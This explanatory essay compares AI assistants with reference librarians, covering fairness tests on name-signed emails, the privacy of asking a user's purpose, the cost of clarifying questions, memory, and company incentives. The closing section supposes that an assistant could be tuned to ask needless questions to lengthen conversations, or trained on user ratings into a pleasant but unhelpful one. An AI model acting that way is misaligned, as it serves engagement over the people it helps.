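Researchers have tested human staff by sending libraries the same questions under different names. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) summarizes three of these experiments. In 2006, Shachaf and Horowitz found that questions sent under African American or Arab-sounding names got less complete and less courteous replies than those sent under white Christian or Jewish names. Hamer emailed 24 academic libraries in England for a 2021 study, in which the Black African persona got the worst service and the North Asian persona got the best. In 2023, Vladoiu and colleagues found mostly equal service at American libraries.

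Wang and colleagues had three small open models from 2024 answer emails as librarians. The emails asked standard questions and were signed with names typical of different groups. Each model wrote 2,500 replies for academic libraries and another 2,500 for public ones. If a model treats groups differently, another program should be able to predict the sender's group from the reply. With six racial and ethnic groups, random guessing is right 16.7 percent of the time. The program's accuracy was never more than about three percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

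The sender's sex could be guessed better than chance only from Llama 3.1's replies for academic libraries, and those guesses were right less than 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The main clue was that Llama began 66 percent of its replies to women with "Dear" and the person's name, compared with 48 percent of its replies to men.

Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, had already got similar results with six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That paper makes the "Dear" habit sound enormous, because it says that the word makes a reply about 2,700 times more likely to be addressed to a woman. This misreads the units of the statistical model. The paper's own percentages give

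$$\frac{66.2}{48.4} \approx 1.4.$$

These results don't show that AI models are fairer than librarians. The experiments on library staff measured how complete and courteous the replies were, while the 2026 test only counted 50 common words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could use the same words for everybody and still recommend better books to some people than to others.

The emails were also in standard English, and the names were the only sign of race. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which models spoke well of African Americans when race was mentioned openly, but held strongly negative stereotypes about speakers of African American English. In a reference interview, a patron who answers questions writes more and reveals more, so an assistant that treats patrons equally when it sees only their names in one email might not do so after five minutes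 of conversation.

The 2025 test also told the models the sender's role, such as professor, undergraduate or someone outside the university. The program could guess which of the six roles the sender had from Claude 3.5's replies about half the time, compared with one time in six by chance. The paper calls this appropriate professional adjustment. It may be, since a professor and a first-year student often need different explanations. But the paper also raises the concern that librarians give professors and students more attentive service than outsiders, and word counts can't show whether a difference in replies is a suitable adjustment or unequal service. A better test would send questions under different names and roles to both librarians and assistants, continue each conversation to its end, and have judges score the help without seeing the names.

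### Asking about purpose creates a record

A woman can tell a reference librarian why she wants a book on bankruptcy without anyone having to write it down, but if she tells an AI assistant, the company that runs it usually stores what she typed.

The American Library Association's Code of Ethics commits librarians to keeping patrons' requests and reading confidential, and nearly every American state has a law protecting library records. Many libraries also delete loan records once books are returned, so that they have nothing to hand over if the police ask. AI companies have privacy policies too, but they can change those policies, and they have more uses for the data than libraries do. Wang and colleagues warned in 2025 that companies may use conversations for purposes beyond answering the question. A company may also be legally unable to delete conversations. In 2025 an American court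 ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations for several months, including ones that users had deleted, because of a copyright lawsuit.

For her study, Lai, a librarian, removed confidential details from patrons' emails or replaced them with invented ones before pasting the emails into ChatGPT.

Patrick Wilson's privacy argument for taking people at their word is stronger for chatbots, because a user's answer to a clarifying question may stay on a company's computers for years. Defenders of the reference interview can fairly reply that library chat services also keep transcripts, and have even let researchers read them. People also tell chatbots a great deal without being asked, so one more question may add little.

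An assistant can still ask for less information. Like the librarian in the earlier bankruptcy example, it can list the kinds of help available and let the woman pick one. Or it can give a short version of each, so she doesn't have to tell it anything. A library that wants to ask fuller questions could run an open model on its own computers. Wang and colleagues note that this would let the library keep control of the data. The easiest models to run this way are usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

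### A trial answer may cost less than a question

Librarians at Vanderbilt have historically needed about eight hours to write an evidence summary. A ten-minute interview beforehand makes up for the time it takes if it prevents one misdirected summary in 48. An assistant can write its version in about a minute, so most of the time lost to a wrong guess is the reader's.

The chatbots' answers in that study averaged between 286 and 497 words, which takes up to about two minutes to read. If answering a clarifying question takes the user 15 seconds, asking it makes up for that time when it prevents a wrong answer at least one time in eight. That threshold is much higher than one in 48, so an assistant should answer without asking first more often than a librarian does. The threshold drops again when the assistant is about to start a long task, such as compiling a 40-page report.

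The calculation depends on users recognizing a wrong answer when they see one. The patron who wanted driving lessons could tell at once that the librarian had found scuba classes. But the engineer who asked for *Aviation Week* would have recognized the magazine, thanked the assistant and left without anything for her proposal. A quick first answer clears up an ambiguous request well, but it doesn't reveal a need the person never mentioned.

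It often makes sense for an assistant to answer first and conduct the reference interview afterward. It can give the latest issue of the magazine and add, "If this is for a particular project, tell me what you're working on and I can look for more." A user who only wanted the magazine can ignore this. Librarians already have a follow-up question to ask at this point, but they ask it far less often than they should. An assistant could do better by always asking it, although users will soon stop reading the same sentence if it appears after every answer.

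### The assistant may already know the user

According to Taylor, people are less likely to open with a narrow request when they know the librarian well. Some assistants can now serve as that familiar librarian. ChatGPT, for example, has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025.

Memory makes many background questions unnecessary. If a user has already said she is a nursing student, asking about her level of education wastes her time and makes the assistant look forgetful.

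But remembering a user's past conversations doesn't reliably tell an assistant why she is asking a new question. When the nursing student asks about bankruptcy, she may be writing an essay, worrying about her own loans or helping her father. If the assistant assumes the wrong purpose without saying so, she may not find out why the answer was odd. An assistant with a memory therefore has more reason to paraphrase, because doing so shows her its guess: "I'm assuming this is for your health policy course. Is that right?" Even this needs some tact, because if she shares the computer with her family, a remark about debts she mentioned last month could reveal something she had kept from them.

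Memory also makes equal service harder to check. Wang and colleagues changed a name and a job title, and the job title alone was enough to change how the models wrote. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations has far more information than that about the user, including their income, health and religion.

### One habit reaches millions of people

A librarian who never asks clarifying questions lets down her own patrons, but they can get a second opinion from whoever works the next shift. The same habit in a popular assistant affects all its users, and starting a new conversation probably won't help. Wang and colleagues warn that an AI reference service could reproduce unequal access to information on a large scale without the accountability that librarians have.

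Unnecessary questions add up as well. If an assistant asks a million people a day a question that takes ten seconds to answer, they spend

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 10}{3{,}600} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

answering it. This isn't an argument against asking, because the benefits add up too. If a question is worth ten seconds to the average user, it is worth ten million seconds to a million of them. Scale matters for a different reason, which is that nobody's mistakes balance out anyone else's. When a thousand librarians each use their own judgment, some ask too much and others too little. A developer who gets the balance wrong gets it wrong for everybody at once.

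The same fact makes mistakes easier to find and fix. Maryland needed three-day workshops to retrain about 200 librarians, while a developer can change how an assistant behaves for all its users with one update. Researchers can also collect thousands of replies from a model without taking up staff time. Scale therefore gives developers more reason to test their assistants, as librarians test their own service. It also means developers should try a new rule about asking clarifying questions on a small share of conversations first, and check whether people got better answers.

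### The assistant has no colleague at the next desk

When Lai's questions called for a referral, ChatGPT often sent the patron to departments that didn't exist. When a former student wanted a recording of their own composition, ChatGPT suggested the alumni office, which exists, but gave the phone number of the Montreal Neurological Institute. An assistant that can search should be able to find the right number. It still can't take the patron to someone who is expecting them unless the company or library that runs the assistant pays for that person's time.

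This is a reason for AI assistants to answer questions as well as refer them, rather than copy librarians' referrals directly. Librarians could fairly object that this asks too little of AI companies. If an assistant sends its hardest questions to public libraries, the libraries do the work while the company keeps the subscription fees. A company could hire its own reference staff or pay libraries for the questions it sends them.

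### The company may want something different

Librarians ask questions to find out what a patron needs, and a library gains little from keeping the patron at the desk. An AI company may gain from more use, longer conversations, or quick answers that make its product look better than a competitor's. A company that wants long conversations might have its assistant ask more questions than it needs to understand a request, and one that competes on speed might have it ask none, even when the request is unclear.

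Developers can give an assistant such incentives without intending harm. CollabLLM's training balanced a reward for engaging conversations with a penalty for length, but a developer could easily keep the reward and drop the penalty.

Libraries have bad incentives too, since a long line gives librarians a reason to use negative closure. Companies can also argue that competition keeps them honest, because people who dislike one assistant can switch to another in seconds, while a town usually has only one public library. That argument would be more convincing if users could tell good answers from bad ones, but in Owens's study, patrons were much easier to please than the librarians who scored the same chats. A company that follows its users' ratings may therefore produce a pleasant assistant that seldom discovers what people need.

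Librarians and AI assistants also differ on how much the person should learn. RUSA's guidelines tell librarians to explain their searches and let patrons take part. In the editorial *AI, libraries, and literacy*, Kraft and two fellow editors of a medical library journal (2026) argue that handing too much thinking to AI threatens the deep thinking that learning depends on. That is a serious worry for a student with an assignment but less so for someone who needs a bus timetable, and plenty of library patrons would also rather have the answer than a lesson. An assistant can't tell from a bare request which kind of person it is dealing with, so it may be worth asking. Its maker has little commercial reason to have it ask, because a user who learns to search well may need the assistant less.
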